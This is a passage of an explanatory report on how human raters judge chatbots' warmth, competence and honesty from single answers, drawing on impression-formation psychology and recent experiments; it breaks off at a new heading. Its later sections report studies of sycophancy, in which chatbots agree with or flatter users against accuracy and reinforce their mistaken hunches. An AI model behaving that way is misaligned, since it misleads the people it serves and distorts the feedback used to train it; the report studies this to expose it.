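# How human raters infer an AI's character from isolated outputs, and where they err

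## What raters see and what they infer

People who read an AI chatbot's answer usually judge the chatbot as well as the answer. They may find the chatbot friendly or curt, well informed or ignorant, honest or evasive. Psychologists use the term "trait inference" for forming a belief about a lasting characteristic from a piece of behaviour, and they have studied it in judgements of people for about a century. Developers train chatbots partly on people's verdicts about single answers, so whatever readers like in one answer can affect how later models behave.

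Suppose someone asks two chatbots whether it is safe to drink tap water that has come out cloudy and white. One replies, "I'm so sorry, that must have been worrying! It's only air in the pipes, and your water is perfectly safe." The other replies, "Probably air bubbles. Fill a glass and wait. If it clears from the bottom up, it was air. If it stays cloudy, ring your supplier." The same model could have written both answers, with a different line of hidden instructions about tone. From these few sentences, a rater may still judge the first chatbot kind and sure of its facts, if a bit glib, and the second competent and straightforward, if a bit cold.

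### Where people judge models on little evidence

Most judgements of AI models rest on isolated outputs, meaning a single response or a few, seen without the model's wider record. Developers pay annotators to compare answers, and an annotator typically sees a prompt, two responses and a form to fill in. On public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, and the site ranks the models by these votes. Ordinary users see more of a model, but nearly all of it is answers to the kinds of question they ask. Someone who has only asked for recipes has little evidence of how the model would handle a legal dispute. The term "rater" here covers all these people, as well as participants in experiments on AI answers.

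Annotators have the most direct influence because their judgments are used in training, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model writes two responses to the same prompt, and an annotator chooses the better one. This choice is called a preference label. The developer uses many such labels to train a second model, the reward model, to score responses so that the ones annotators chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The chatbot then produces more responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The score is called the reward signal. No human reads most of these responses, so the reward model stands in for the annotators, based only on their past choices. Developers also use labels written by other AI models, and automatic checks for tasks such as mathematics, so human preference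 is only part of the signal in current systems.

A preference label records which answer an annotator preferred, but not why. An annotator who prefers the first answer about the tap water may have found the apology considerate, or may have thought "perfectly safe" sounded like someone who knows about plumbing. Nobody asked the annotator what the chatbot is like, but an impression of its character may well have decided the choice.

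### How people judge people

Most of what psychologists know about such impressions comes from experiments on human targets. Asch (1946), in *Forming Impressions of Personality*, read college students a list of an unnamed person's traits and asked them for a short character sketch. Ninety students heard "intelligent, skilful, industrious, warm, determined, practical, cautious", and another 76 heard the same list with "cold" in place of "warm". The students then chose between pairs of opposite traits to describe the person. Of those who heard "warm", 91 per cent thought the person generous, while most of those who heard "cold" thought the person ungenerous. The two groups also differed on whether the person was happy, humorous, popular or ruthless.

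Two more results from the same paper are relevant to raters who see very little. When Asch left out both "warm" and "cold", 23 of 56 students still described the person as warm, and their other choices were almost identical to those of students who had heard the word. They had assumed the person was warm and reasoned from that assumption. The order of the words also affected impressions. Most listeners thought a person described as "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious" was able but had some faults. When they heard the same words in reverse order, listeners thought the person's problems got in the way of his abilities. Asch proposed that the first words set a direction and listeners interpreted the later ones to fit it.

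These experiments are old and used adjectives instead of behaviour, and attempts to replicate them have had mixed results. FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, an entry in an online atlas of replication attempts, lists one study that found a small effect of order and another, by Nauts and colleagues in 2014, that found no evidence that warmth is especially dominant. The general finding that people infer a whole character from a few details does not depend on warmth having the most influence.

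Warmth does keep appearing, though, in research that uses quite different methods. In *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, Fiske, Cuddy and Glick (2007) argue that people judge each other on two dimensions, warmth and competence. Warmth is whether the other person means well, and includes friendliness, helpfulness, sincerity and trustworthiness. Competence is whether that person is able to act on those intentions, and includes intelligence, skill and efficacy. In one line of work they review, the two dimensions accounted for 82 per cent of the variance in how people perceived everyday social behaviour.

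Honesty doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Fiske and colleagues group it with warmth, but concede that one could quibble over combining trust with warmth. In Asch's data, switching "warm" to "cold" hardly changed judgements of honesty or reliability. So it would be rash to assume, without testing it on chatbots, that raters automatically see a chatbot with a kind manner as truthful.

Fiske and colleagues also find that people give more weight to bad acts when judging warmth and to good performances when judging competence. A single mean or deceitful act badly damages an impression of warmth, because people assume that anyone can be nice when it suits them. But they assume that only a clever person can behave cleverly, so one impressive act greatly improves an impression of competence and a few blunders do little harm, as with the absent-minded professor. These are rules of thumb about humans,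 and a chatbot can answer a hard question brilliantly and then fail an easier one. A rater who has seen only the first answer will infer that the chatbot is generally competent, as they would with a person.

The halo effect is the tendency for an overall impression, or one salient trait, to colour judgements of separate qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike coined the term in 1920 after studying ratings of military personnel. According to an early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets for intelligence correlated at .64 with the ratings for character and .51 with those for physique (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The cadets' actual intelligence and physique were probably less closely related than that.

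Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, point out that correlated ratings cannot establish a halo effect, since the qualities may really go together in the people judged. Their experiment avoided this problem by holding the person constant. They filmed a Belgian instructor in two interviews of about seven minutes, warm and respectful of his students in one, cold and distrustful in the other, and showed one version or the other to 118 students. Most of those who saw the warm version found his physical appearance appealing, while most of those who saw the cold version found it irritating. About half the warm group liked his accent, while the great majority of the cold group did not. Another 34 students, who watched the tapes without sound, rated his looks and mannerisms almost the same in both versions, so what he said had changed how the other students judged his looks.

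This effect is stronger than guessing at something unseen. The students could see the man's face, and their liking for him altered a judgement they could have made independently. They were also unaware of this. Most denied that liking him had influenced their other ratings, and those who saw the cold version believed the reverse, that his looks and accent had made them dislike him. If annotators are like these students, asking them to explain a label will not reliably reveal a halo effect, and researchers have had to look for it in AI annotation by other means.

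Correspondence bias is a different mistake, that of reading behaviour as character when the situation already explains it. People who make it break the discounting principle, which Gilbert and Malone describe in *The Correspondence Bias* (1995). Under this principle, an act should not be attributed to someone's disposition if the circumstances were enough to cause it. For example, a balloon that rises on a windy day may or may not contain helium, because the wind could have lifted it. In the classic experiment, by Jones and Harris in 1967, students read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Some were told that a debate coach had assigned the writer's side. They still inferred that the writer leaned towards that side, though much less strongly than students who believed the writer had chosen freely.

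A rater sees only part of the situation that produced a chatbot's answer. That situation includes the user's wording and, very often, hidden instructions from the company that runs the service, which set a persona, a tone or a list of forbidden subjects. Gilbert and Malone list four causes of correspondence bias, including lack of awareness of the situation and incomplete correction, where people know about the pressure but allow too little for it. Someone rating an isolated output is prone to both. A rater who reads a chatbot's fierce defence of a tax policy may not know that the user asked for a debate speech, and Jones and Harris's evidence suggests that telling the rater would only partly help.

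### When the other party is a program

People usually apply these habits of judging other people to software too. Between 1964 and 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, which IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* calls the first chatbot. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by rearranging the user's own words. Given "You are very helpful", the program swapped "you" for "I", matched the result to a stored pattern, and put the words after the verb into a template to produce "What makes you think I am very helpful". The therapy setting suited this method because patients assume that a therapist's questions have a purpose. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking, not that the therapist has never heard of boats.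 ELIZA's users made the same assumption, and some were hard to convince that no person was typing.

The ELIZA effect now refers to any case where users read more understanding or empathy into a program than its workings justify. It is a form of anthropomorphism, which means attributing human characteristics such as feelings or intentions to something that is not human. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University found something similar with much plainer machines, in research they called "computers are social actors". In one experiment, people worked with a computer and then assessed its performance. They were kinder when the same computer asked for the assessment than when a different one did, much as they might soften criticism given face to face. The participants were used to computers and denied that they would ever be polite to one.

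In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) propose one cognitive factor and two motives that affect whether people anthropomorphise. The cognitive factor is how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to fit the case. *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review of research on children and voice assistants, traces that knowledge to the experience of being a person and of dealing with others. The two motives are wanting to understand and predict something, and wanting company. Fluent language calls up knowledge of humans in both a paid annotator comparing outputs and a lonely user, but their different motives may lead them to read the same sentence differently.

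Fluent language sets current chatbots apart from ELIZA, which broke down quickly under questioning. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression of a mind behind well-formed text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Until recently only people produced varied and apt language at length, so readers had good reason to take it as a sign of human thought. Freire and colleagues add that the impression may persist even when readers know they are dealing with a computer. They do not conclude that every psychological description of an AI is mistaken, and a description such as "this chatbot is careful" may be true in a useful sense.

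In *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, Phillips and de Visser (2026) recommend distinguishing a robot's design from what people infer about it. The distinction also helps with chatbots. In the tap-water answer, "I'm so sorry" is a humanlike feature of the text, and the reader adds the belief that the chatbot cares. Phillips and de Visser describe a loop in which a feature prompts an attribution, later behaviour confirms or corrects it, and the observer's picture improves. A rater judging isolated outputs stops after the attribution, because they record a verdict and move on to a different pair before seeing any later behaviour.

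### When a trait inference is right

Calling any of these inferences an error requires a standard. For this report, a trait inference is right if it predicts behaviour across prompts and contexts. A rater who reads one answer and decides that the model is honest is predicting that it will mostly tell the truth or admit ignorance on other subjects, and when a falsehood would please the user more. The inference is right if the model does so, and partly right if it does so about history but not about its own mistakes. Prediction is a better standard here than logic, by which the students who read the assigned Castro essays were wrong because they broke the discounting principle. Gilbert and Malone acknowledge that some psychologists doubt whether breaking such rules does people much harm, and a conclusion that breaks the rule can still be true. Writers may, for instance, often half believe the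 side a coach gives them.

This standard leaves open whether a model has anything like a mind, which raters could hardly settle from two paragraphs of text. It also means that a halo is not always a fault. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, a pilot study of a type of selection interview, separates valid from invalid halo and notes that an overall impression can improve specific ratings when it is a fair preview of them. If models that write clearly also tend to get their facts right, a rater who infers accuracy from clarity will do better than chance. Whether clarity and accuracy go together depends on the models and can change from one generation to the next.

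An inference can fail in different ways. One is that the rater misreads the cue, meaning the feature of the output that prompted the inference. A rater of the tap-water answers, for example, might take "perfectly safe" as a sign that the answer rests on solid knowledge. That is a misreading if the model uses equally firm wording when it is guessing. A researcher could check by collecting many firmly worded answers and counting how many are correct.

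A rater can read an answer correctly and still generalise too far from it. The second chatbot did express suitable doubt and suggest a sensible check. But a rater who concludes that it will do the same with a question about drug doses has gone beyond the evidence, and can learn how far only by seeing the chatbot's answers to other questions.

The remaining error is to let one trait affect the rating of another. The rater likes the sympathetic tone of the first answer and so rates its facts as more accurate. Researchers can test for this with Nisbett and Wilson's design, keeping the facts fixed and varying the warmth to see whether the accuracy ratings change.

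It matters which error a rater is making because the errors need different remedies. Seeing more outputs helps a rater who has generalised too far, but not one who mistakes confidence for knowledge, since a hundred confident answers will only make that rater more certain. Even when raters have a separate scale for each quality, their impression of one may still colour their ratings of the others, as happened in Thorndike's study, where cadets received separate scores for intelligence and physique.

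## How wording and presentation shape perceived warmth, competence and trust

People saw personalities in chatbots well before chatbots could write fluently. *Perceiving artificial social agents* (Holtgraves, Ross and colleagues, 2007) reports three experiments in which people chatted with a bot and then described it. Although the participants knew it was a computer program, they largely agreed about its personality on the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and distress). Small details changed their impressions, including whether the bot used the person's first name and how long it took to reply. People who found the bot more neurotic chatted with it for less time.

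People judge AI systems on warmth and competence, the same two dimensions on which they judge each other. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023), in *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, ran nine studies with 3,300 people, mostly on systems such as Siri, the Go program AlphaGo and Netflix's film recommendations, which are older than today's chatbots. When 99 people wrote down their impressions of such systems, about 9 per cent of their words concerned warmth and 11 per cent competence. In the last study, 1,040 people played a game with AI agents for small sums of money. They judged an agent warmer if the researchers had trained it to share more, and more competent if it moved by itself than if it waited for them to click a button, although waiting for a click doesn't necessarily make an agent worse at the game.

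Someone reading a chatbot's answer has less information than these players did. Often they have only the words and how they appear on the screen, and researchers have varied both.

### Tone and empathy

A company can set a chatbot's tone through hidden instructions or through training. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) used instructions to vary the manner of one model, Google's Gemini 2.0. The 115 participants, mostly of student age, each talked to it about one assigned topic: biology, nineteenth-century American history, healthy living or relationships. For 58 of them, the instructions set warmth and competence separately to a minimal, medium or maximal level. For the other 57, the instructions varied cognitive empathy (grasping someone's point of view) and affective empathy (sharing someone's feelings) in the same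 way. Each participant encountered all nine combinations and rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after every two exchanges. The study included over 2,000 interactions.

Warmth and cognitive empathy affected all six main outcomes: how human the chatbot seemed, how much people trusted it, how similar and how close they felt to it, and how useful and how frustrating they found it. Competence affected all of these except how human the chatbot seemed. Affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human and made people feel more similar and closer to it, but had no detectable effect on trust, perceived usefulness or frustration.

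Raising a chatbot's warmth from minimal to maximal increased ratings of its human-likeness by 1.3 points and trust by 0.6, while the same change in competence increased trust by 2.3. Most of the gain came between minimal and medium. Going from medium to maximal warmth made no significant difference to human-likeness or trust.

The large effect of competence may reflect the content of the answers as well as their wording. Gemini wrote each answer from scratch, so when instructed to be minimally competent it may have given worse answers, which people would have been right to trust less. The prompt also described competence as including confidence, and a confident tone can itself make facts seem more accurate. Warmth has a similar problem, since the prompt's definition covered trustworthiness and sincerity as well as friendliness. Raters clearly noticed the different manners, but the experiment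 cannot separate the effect of tone on trust from the effect of content.

Raters also had trouble telling the two kinds of empathy apart. When the researchers raised affective empathy from minimal to maximal, ratings of how well the chatbot understood people's perspective rose by 0.46 points. Raising cognitive empathy, which should have had the larger effect, added only 0.31. People seem to take a sympathetic phrase as evidence of understanding. Making the chatbot maximally rather than minimally competent also raised its warmth rating by almost 0.9 points, averaged over the levels of warmth the researchers had set.

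The topic of conversation also affected how human the chatbot seemed. In the warmth and competence group, people who discussed relationships or healthy living rated its human-likeness at about 4.1, compared with 3.3 among those who discussed biology or history. Trust did not differ significantly between the two sets of topics. Part of what raters take for the chatbot's character may therefore come from the topic.

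### Expressed personality

Rahman and Desai (2025), in *Vibe Check*, varied a whole personality at once. They asked 150 American adults to plan a one-day trip to New York with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Everyone had the same task, the same text-only interface and the same ten-minute limit. Fifty people used a chatbot with all the Big Five traits set low, fifty used one with all of them at a medium level, and fifty one with all of them high. (For this purpose emotional stability took the place of neuroticism, its opposite.)

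Northeastern Global News' *People prefer to talk to chatbots that share similar personality traits* gives the three chatbots' replies to a question about cultural activities in Manhattan. All three suggested a Broadway show and the Museum of Modern Art. The low version named them and asked, "Any of these interest you?" The medium version added that the museum had "world-class art collections" and that a show would be "unforgettable". The high version began, "Manhattan is like a cultural playground! How exciting!"

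The medium chatbot scored higher than the low one on all six measures (intelligence, enjoyment, human-likeness, intention to adopt, trust and likeability), but significantly higher than the high one only on intelligence and likeability. The paper's abstract describes the medium level as significantly better than both extremes on every measure, which the trust ratings do not support. Average trust was 5.3 out of 7 for the low version, 5.8 for the medium and 5.5 for the high, and only the difference between low and medium was significant.

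Desai guesses that people cooled on the high version because "Nobody likes a try-hard." That may be right, but the design can't test it because all five traits varied together. A chatbot that is low on everything is less chatty, less organised and less emotionally steady, and any of these could have put people off.

People also gave higher ratings to chatbots whose personalities resembled their own, which is the result in the news article's headline. The correlations were modest, between .23 and .30, and the medium chatbot was also the closest match on average. When Rahman and Desai controlled for which chatbot each person had used, similarity explained only another 2.5 per cent of the variance in trust, and less in the other ratings for which they give a figure. Most of the apparent effect of similarity could therefore come from people preferring the medium chatbot.

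### Dialect

*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people prefer a chatbot that uses their own dialect, as they might if they like chatbots that resemble them. The participants were 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of queer slang. They watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. An AI offered suggestions in standard American English for one video and in the participant's own dialect for the other.

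The suggestions came from templates rather than a live model. The researchers started with stock phrases that were friendly and moderately confident in tone, translated them with GPT-4, and kept the translations that at least four out of five checkers recognised as the dialect. They aimed to vary the dialect while keeping the warmth and confidence of the suggestions much the same.

Speakers of African American English trusted the standard version more than the dialect version, and found it more satisfying and less frustrating. These differences were small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. Speakers of queer slang showed no significant difference in trust. They felt more "social presence" (a sense of connection) with the slang version but also found it more frustrating. The figures cover only people who recognised the dialect.

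Participants interpreted the same cue differently. One thought that the standard version sounded "like an intelligent being" and that the other didn't know how to speak proper English, inferring ability from dialect alone. Another disliked the idea of such language from an AI "programmed by someone who isn't Black", and so was judging the chatbot's makers as well as the chatbot. Others enjoyed it ("I enjoy being called diva!"). All of them were reacting to GPT-4's imitation of a dialect, which several found forced. A more convincing imitation might be received better or might offend more.

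### Speed and manner of display

The speed at which a chatbot's text appears affects what people think, even though it usually depends on computing power or interface design. Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, gave 297 people short pieces of creative and professional writing to read, each with a continuation that an AI tool appeared to add on request. The researchers had prepared all the texts beforehand and varied only how the continuation appeared: at 160 words per minute (a little faster than human typing), at 600, at 6,000, or in one of two deliberately odd ways, with the letters filling in from the end backwards or in random order. They paired texts with display styles at random, so no style had the benefit of better writing. This separates the effect of presentation from that of content more cleanly than experiments on tone and personality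 do, because a chatbot's wording is at least part of its answer.

Participants rated how far they agreed that the AI interacted like a human, from −2 to 2. The slow and medium speeds averaged 0.75 and 0.78, the fast speed 0.53, backwards 0.16 and random order almost exactly zero. Display style accounted for roughly 7 per cent of the variation in these ratings (a partial eta squared of 0.07), a modest effect, much of it due to the backwards and random-order displays. The fast speed scored only about a quarter of a point below the slower ones.

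Display style explained about 19 per cent of the variation in how comfortable the text was to read, but only about 3 per cent of the variation in trust and about 2 per cent in perceived quality. Trust did not differ significantly between the three normal speeds, and fell only when the AI's letters appeared in reverse or random order. Zhou and colleagues had predicted no effect on perceived quality because the texts were the same, but people rated the text highest at the medium speed.

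Some participants gave explanations that matched the results. One wrote that the slow display "gives you an illusion that the computer is using more power" and so suggests an accurate response. Another thought the random style was more creative. Participants only imagined being the writers, so people working on their own text might react more strongly, or might be too busy to notice the display style.

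### Why agreement does not show accuracy

When many people independently describe a chatbot in the same way, as the participants in 2007 did, their description may still be wrong. They have all read similar words and learned from dealing with people what such words usually mean. If what they learned doesn't apply to chatbots, they will all make the same mistake.

A little algebra makes this clearer. Suppose that a rater's score for a chatbot's honesty is T + B + e. Here T is how honestly the chatbot behaves across many situations, B is what its manner adds to everybody's score, and e is the individual rater's quirk. Averaging over many raters makes the quirks cancel out, but it does nothing to B, so a thousand raters will settle very precisely on T + B. Now suppose that two people rate a whole set of chatbots, and that T, B and e vary independently. The correlation between their scores is

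(var T + var B) / (var T + var B + var e),

where "var" stands for variance, the spread of each quantity. The correlation can be close to 1 even when var T is zero. If a set of equally honest chatbots differed only in manner, raters could agree almost perfectly about which of them were the honest ones.

The experiment by Kadambi and colleagues partly illustrates this, since the same model, Gemini 2.0, came across as warm or cold depending on its instructions. A participant who met the cold version and concluded that the model itself was cold would have been wrong, but might still have predicted correctly how the chatbot would behave under the same instructions. It therefore matters whether a trait inference is about a model or about a model with a particular prompt.

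Checking the ratings' accuracy requires comparing them with a record of how the chatbot behaves on other occasions. Disagreement among raters is more informative about accuracy than agreement, because raters who contradict each other about the same chatbot can't all be right.

### Rated trust and acting on advice

Most of the trust figures so far come from questionnaires. Kadambi and colleagues asked a single question, "To what extent do you trust this AI?" Someone can answer 6 out of 7 and still ignore the chatbot's recommendations, or answer 3 and follow them because nothing better is available. Researchers call following an AI's advice in a decision "reliance", and they measure it by what people choose.

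The dialect study measured both ratings and reliance. Basoah and colleagues counted how often participants accepted the AI's suggested answers to questions about the videos instead of working out the answers themselves. Speakers of African American English relied slightly more on the standard version, by 0.12 standard deviations, compared with a difference of 0.19 in trust. Speakers of queer slang felt more connected to the slang version but tended to rely on it less, though the difference in reliance was not significant. Across participants, ratings and reliance were only loosely related. Satisfaction tracked reliance best, with correlations between .29 and .44.

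In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) kept an AI's arguments fixed and measured both trust and decisions. Their 407 UK participants read about an invented city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended a budget that would cover the project's risks but leave less money for other public services. Participants approved or rejected the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which used the same prepared arguments against the experts in every version. Some versions were warm, with emojis and praise for the question, and some related the explanation to the participant's work, studies or hobbies. Participants then decided on the budget again.

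Neither warmth nor personal references detectably changed trust. Either one alone made the assistant less persuasive, with people's confidence in the experts falling about 7 points less than with the plain version. With both, the assistant was about as persuasive as the plain version. People's decisions did not differ detectably between versions. Across the versions, 54 to 60 per cent of those who had first approved the budget now rejected it, while only 9.5 per cent of those who had first rejected it switched to the experts' view. No group decided twice without talking to the assistant, so some people may have changed their minds anyway, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a one-sided shift.

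The weak effect of warmth on trust is consistent with Kadambi and colleagues' finding that most of the benefit comes from not being cold. The neutral assistants in the flood-barrier experiment already scored about 4.5 out of 7 for warmth, so the emojis could add little further benefit.

Yazan and colleagues asked separately about trust in the assistant's competence and emotional trust, which roughly means feeling at ease with it. Only trust in competence predicted reliance, and not strongly (a standardised coefficient of .21, p = .04). The participant's first decision was a much better predictor (.48). Agreeable people relied on the assistant less. People who described themselves as more familiar with AI relied on the assistant more but trusted its competence less, so their trust ratings would have wrongly suggested that they relied on it less. Participants rated their trust after deciding,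 so some may have rated the assistant highly because they had just sided with it.

Warmth matters more when people could lose money through the other party's selfishness. In *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026) had 400 Americans play a trust game. The player starts with ten tokens, each worth a penny, and can send any number of them to a recipient. The experimenter triples the tokens sent, and the recipient can return any amount. A short description presented the recipient as a human or an AI agent, as a partner who wants what's best for you or an opponent who wants what's best for itself, and as having a skill of 1 or 10 out of 10. People sent an average of 6.3 tokens to the well-meaning AI and 3.5 to the selfish one, compared with 6.3 and 4.9 for humans. Skill made a difference of only 0.7 of a token overall, although the researchers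 had expected it to matter more than warmth when the recipient was an AI. Similarly, in a money game run by McKee and colleagues, first impressions of warmth predicted how much people gave in the opening round, but first impressions of competence did not.

This result probably doesn't contradict the chatbot experiment, in which competence did far more for trust than warmth did. People seem to look for whichever quality the decision calls for, such as knowledge when they ask a chatbot about biology, or willingness to give some money back when they hand it to a partner. Participants in the trust game were also told the recipient's intentions outright, whereas a friendly tone only hints at them.

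Preference labels are more like questionnaire responses than decisions about which answer to follow. Annotators rarely have to act on the answers they compare, so we can't tell from a label favouring the warmer answer which one the annotator would have followed.

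## When agreement and flattery are taken for quality

A chatbot can also gain a rater's approval by taking the rater's side. Researchers call it "sycophancy" when a chatbot tells users what they want to hear, through agreement or flattery, at the expense of accuracy. Someone who asks whether they were right to skip a friend's wedding, and is told they were, may think better of the chatbot even though they learned little that they didn't already believe.

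### Agreement as evidence about an adviser

People often have to judge an adviser without knowing how good the adviser's past answers were. *Knowledge through social networks* describes one way to do this, by considering how plausible the adviser's statement already seems. People do appear to judge this way, since participants in the experiments in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* rated sources as more reliable after the sources made claims the participants expected.

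Judging an adviser by whether they agree with you is reasonable if their opinion is independent. Suppose you are 90 per cent sure of something, and you think an adviser is equally likely to be an expert who is always right or a guesser who is right half the time. You would expect an expert to agree with you 90 per cent of the time and a guesser 50 per cent of the time. If the adviser agrees, the probability that they are an expert rises from 50 per cent to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 64 per cent. If they disagree, it falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 17 per cent. The calculation is the same if you are wrong, in which case you will place more trust in advisers who share your mistake.

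A flatterer always agrees with the rater, so agreement is slightly better evidence of flattery than of expertise. A rater who never considers flattery will attribute the agreement to expertise.

Sycophancy can also distort the user's own beliefs, which leaves the user with no independent check on the answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models a user who tells a chatbot a hunch, h\*, and receives an example, d. By Bayes' rule, the user's new belief in any hypothesis h is proportional to p(d | h) × p(h), the probability of seeing d if h were true times the user's earlier belief in h. If the examples come from the world as it is, the user eventually favors the hypothesis that best predicts the world. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws its examples from p(d | h\*), so they fit the hunch whether or not it is true. The user, who otherwise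 reasons correctly, mistakes them for independent evidence and grows surer of h\*. Averaged over many users with different hunches, belief in each hypothesis stays where it started.

Batista and Griffiths tested the model on 557 people, who had to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was "three even numbers", but people naturally guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. Participants stated a guess in each of three rounds, and between rounds OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. When the sequences came from a fixed list of random even numbers, 29.5 per cent of participants found the rule. Only 8.4 per cent did when the chatbot was told to fit its sequences to their guess, and 5.9 per cent when it had no instructions about choosing sequences. Confidence rose by 9.5 and 5.4 points out of 100 in these two groups, and fell by 57 points among people who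 saw random sequences. The chatbot could therefore mislead people using only true examples. More people in the random group dropped out before the final confidence rating (16 per cent, against 2 per cent in the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed), but that is unlikely to account for so large a gap in confidence.

### Quality, trust and objectivity

Batista and Griffiths measured what people believed about the rule. Other researchers have asked people whether a chatbot's answer is good, whether the chatbot deserves trust, and whether it is objective. These three judgements can differ. For example, an able and honest defence lawyer may write an excellent letter that nobody would call objective.

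Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked about all three judgements. They first found that, on average, 11 models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. On Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. Cheng and colleagues ran these tests in 2025, so the rates may not hold for current models.

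They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the writer of one of four such posts and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were in the wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written the supportive replies without being told to be supportive. The researchers had it write the critical ones in the same style, using Reddit readers' arguments. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Hidden instructions told the model to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

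The table shows how ratings of the supportive chatbot differed from those of the critical one in one of the imagined-dispute experiments (804 people) and in the live chats.

| What participants rated | Imagined dispute | Own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |
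| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |

A 9 per cent difference in quality is about half a point on a seven-point scale. The trust questions are more revealing because they concern character traits. Trust in ability combined ratings of how dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous the chatbot was. A reply about a family quarrel gives almost no evidence of whether a chatbot is consistent or meticulous, but people rated the chatbot higher when it took their side.

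Participants who had read support were also less likely to apologise or admit fault in messages to the other person in the dispute: 50 per cent did so, compared with 75 per cent of those who had read criticism. In the remaining experiment, some participants believed that a human had written the reply. They rated it higher in quality and trusted its source more, but support swayed them only as much as it swayed the others, so labelling a reply as AI-written may not protect people from its influence.

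The evidence on objectivity is thinner. Cheng and colleagues asked about it in only one experiment, and report that support had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser objective. The preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), also reports how many participants called the chatbot objective or unbiased when they wrote down their impressions. About 7 per cent did so when the chatbot had been instructed to take the user's side, and 8 per cent when it had been instructed to find fault, which is not a significant difference. Few people raised the subject, so the count is weak evidence of what the rest thought.

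Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found that participants regarded sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. We would expect this if people judge bias relative to their own views.

All the figures from Cheng and colleagues compare a chatbot that backs the user with one that condemns them. The study had no neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. The gap between flattery and a fair answer could therefore be smaller than 9 per cent. For the live chats, the researchers asked for ambiguous disputes, so a chatbot that always blamed the user must sometimes have been unfair, and people who marked it down for that were right to. This is less of a problem for the imagined disputes, because Reddit readers had already judged the writer to be in the wrong.

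### An assistant told to put accuracy first

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas, including a baseline with no persona instructions to show the model's ordinary behaviour for comparison. The "objective" persona was told to judge claims on their merits and change its position only if the user offered a real reason. The "soft-sycophantic" persona affirmed first and raised concerns gently, while the "hard-sycophantic" one agreed even against its own knowledge.

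All four scored between 53 and 54 per cent on general knowledge questions. They differed when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The objective persona finished with 82 per cent of its answers correct, the baseline with 60, the soft-sycophantic persona with 45 and the hard-sycophantic one with 9.

Two hundred people then talked with one of the personas about three policies: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. On average, they rated the objective persona 3.66 out of 5 for respect, against 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic one. The objective persona also scored lower than the other three on satisfaction, and lower than the baseline on trust (3.73 against 4.26). The two sycophantic personas did no better on any of these measures than the baseline, an ordinary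 model that already agreed with users a good deal.

People became slightly more confident in their opinions on average, and the size of the change did not differ significantly between personas. But confidence fell in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the objective persona, 9.7 per cent of those with the hard-sycophantic persona and 3.6 per cent of those with the baseline. The overall difference between personas in how often confidence fell narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of outcomes tested (p = .056). These results are too mixed to conclude that agreement protects confidence and disagreement lowers it.

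Another 198 people wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They revised each draft after at least two rounds of feedback from one of four personas. Those with the objective persona added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those with the soft-sycophantic one. An AI grader that did not know which persona had given the feedback scored the drafts from 0 to 5. Scores rose by 0.34 points with the objective persona and 0.24 with the hard-sycophantic one, but the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably across the four personas. The tasks were easy and most participants described their English as advanced, so there was little room for better feedback to improve the emails.

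These results also don't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the accuracy figures come from TruthfulQA, while the ratings come from discussions of policy questions that have no agreed answer.

### Courtesy or agreement

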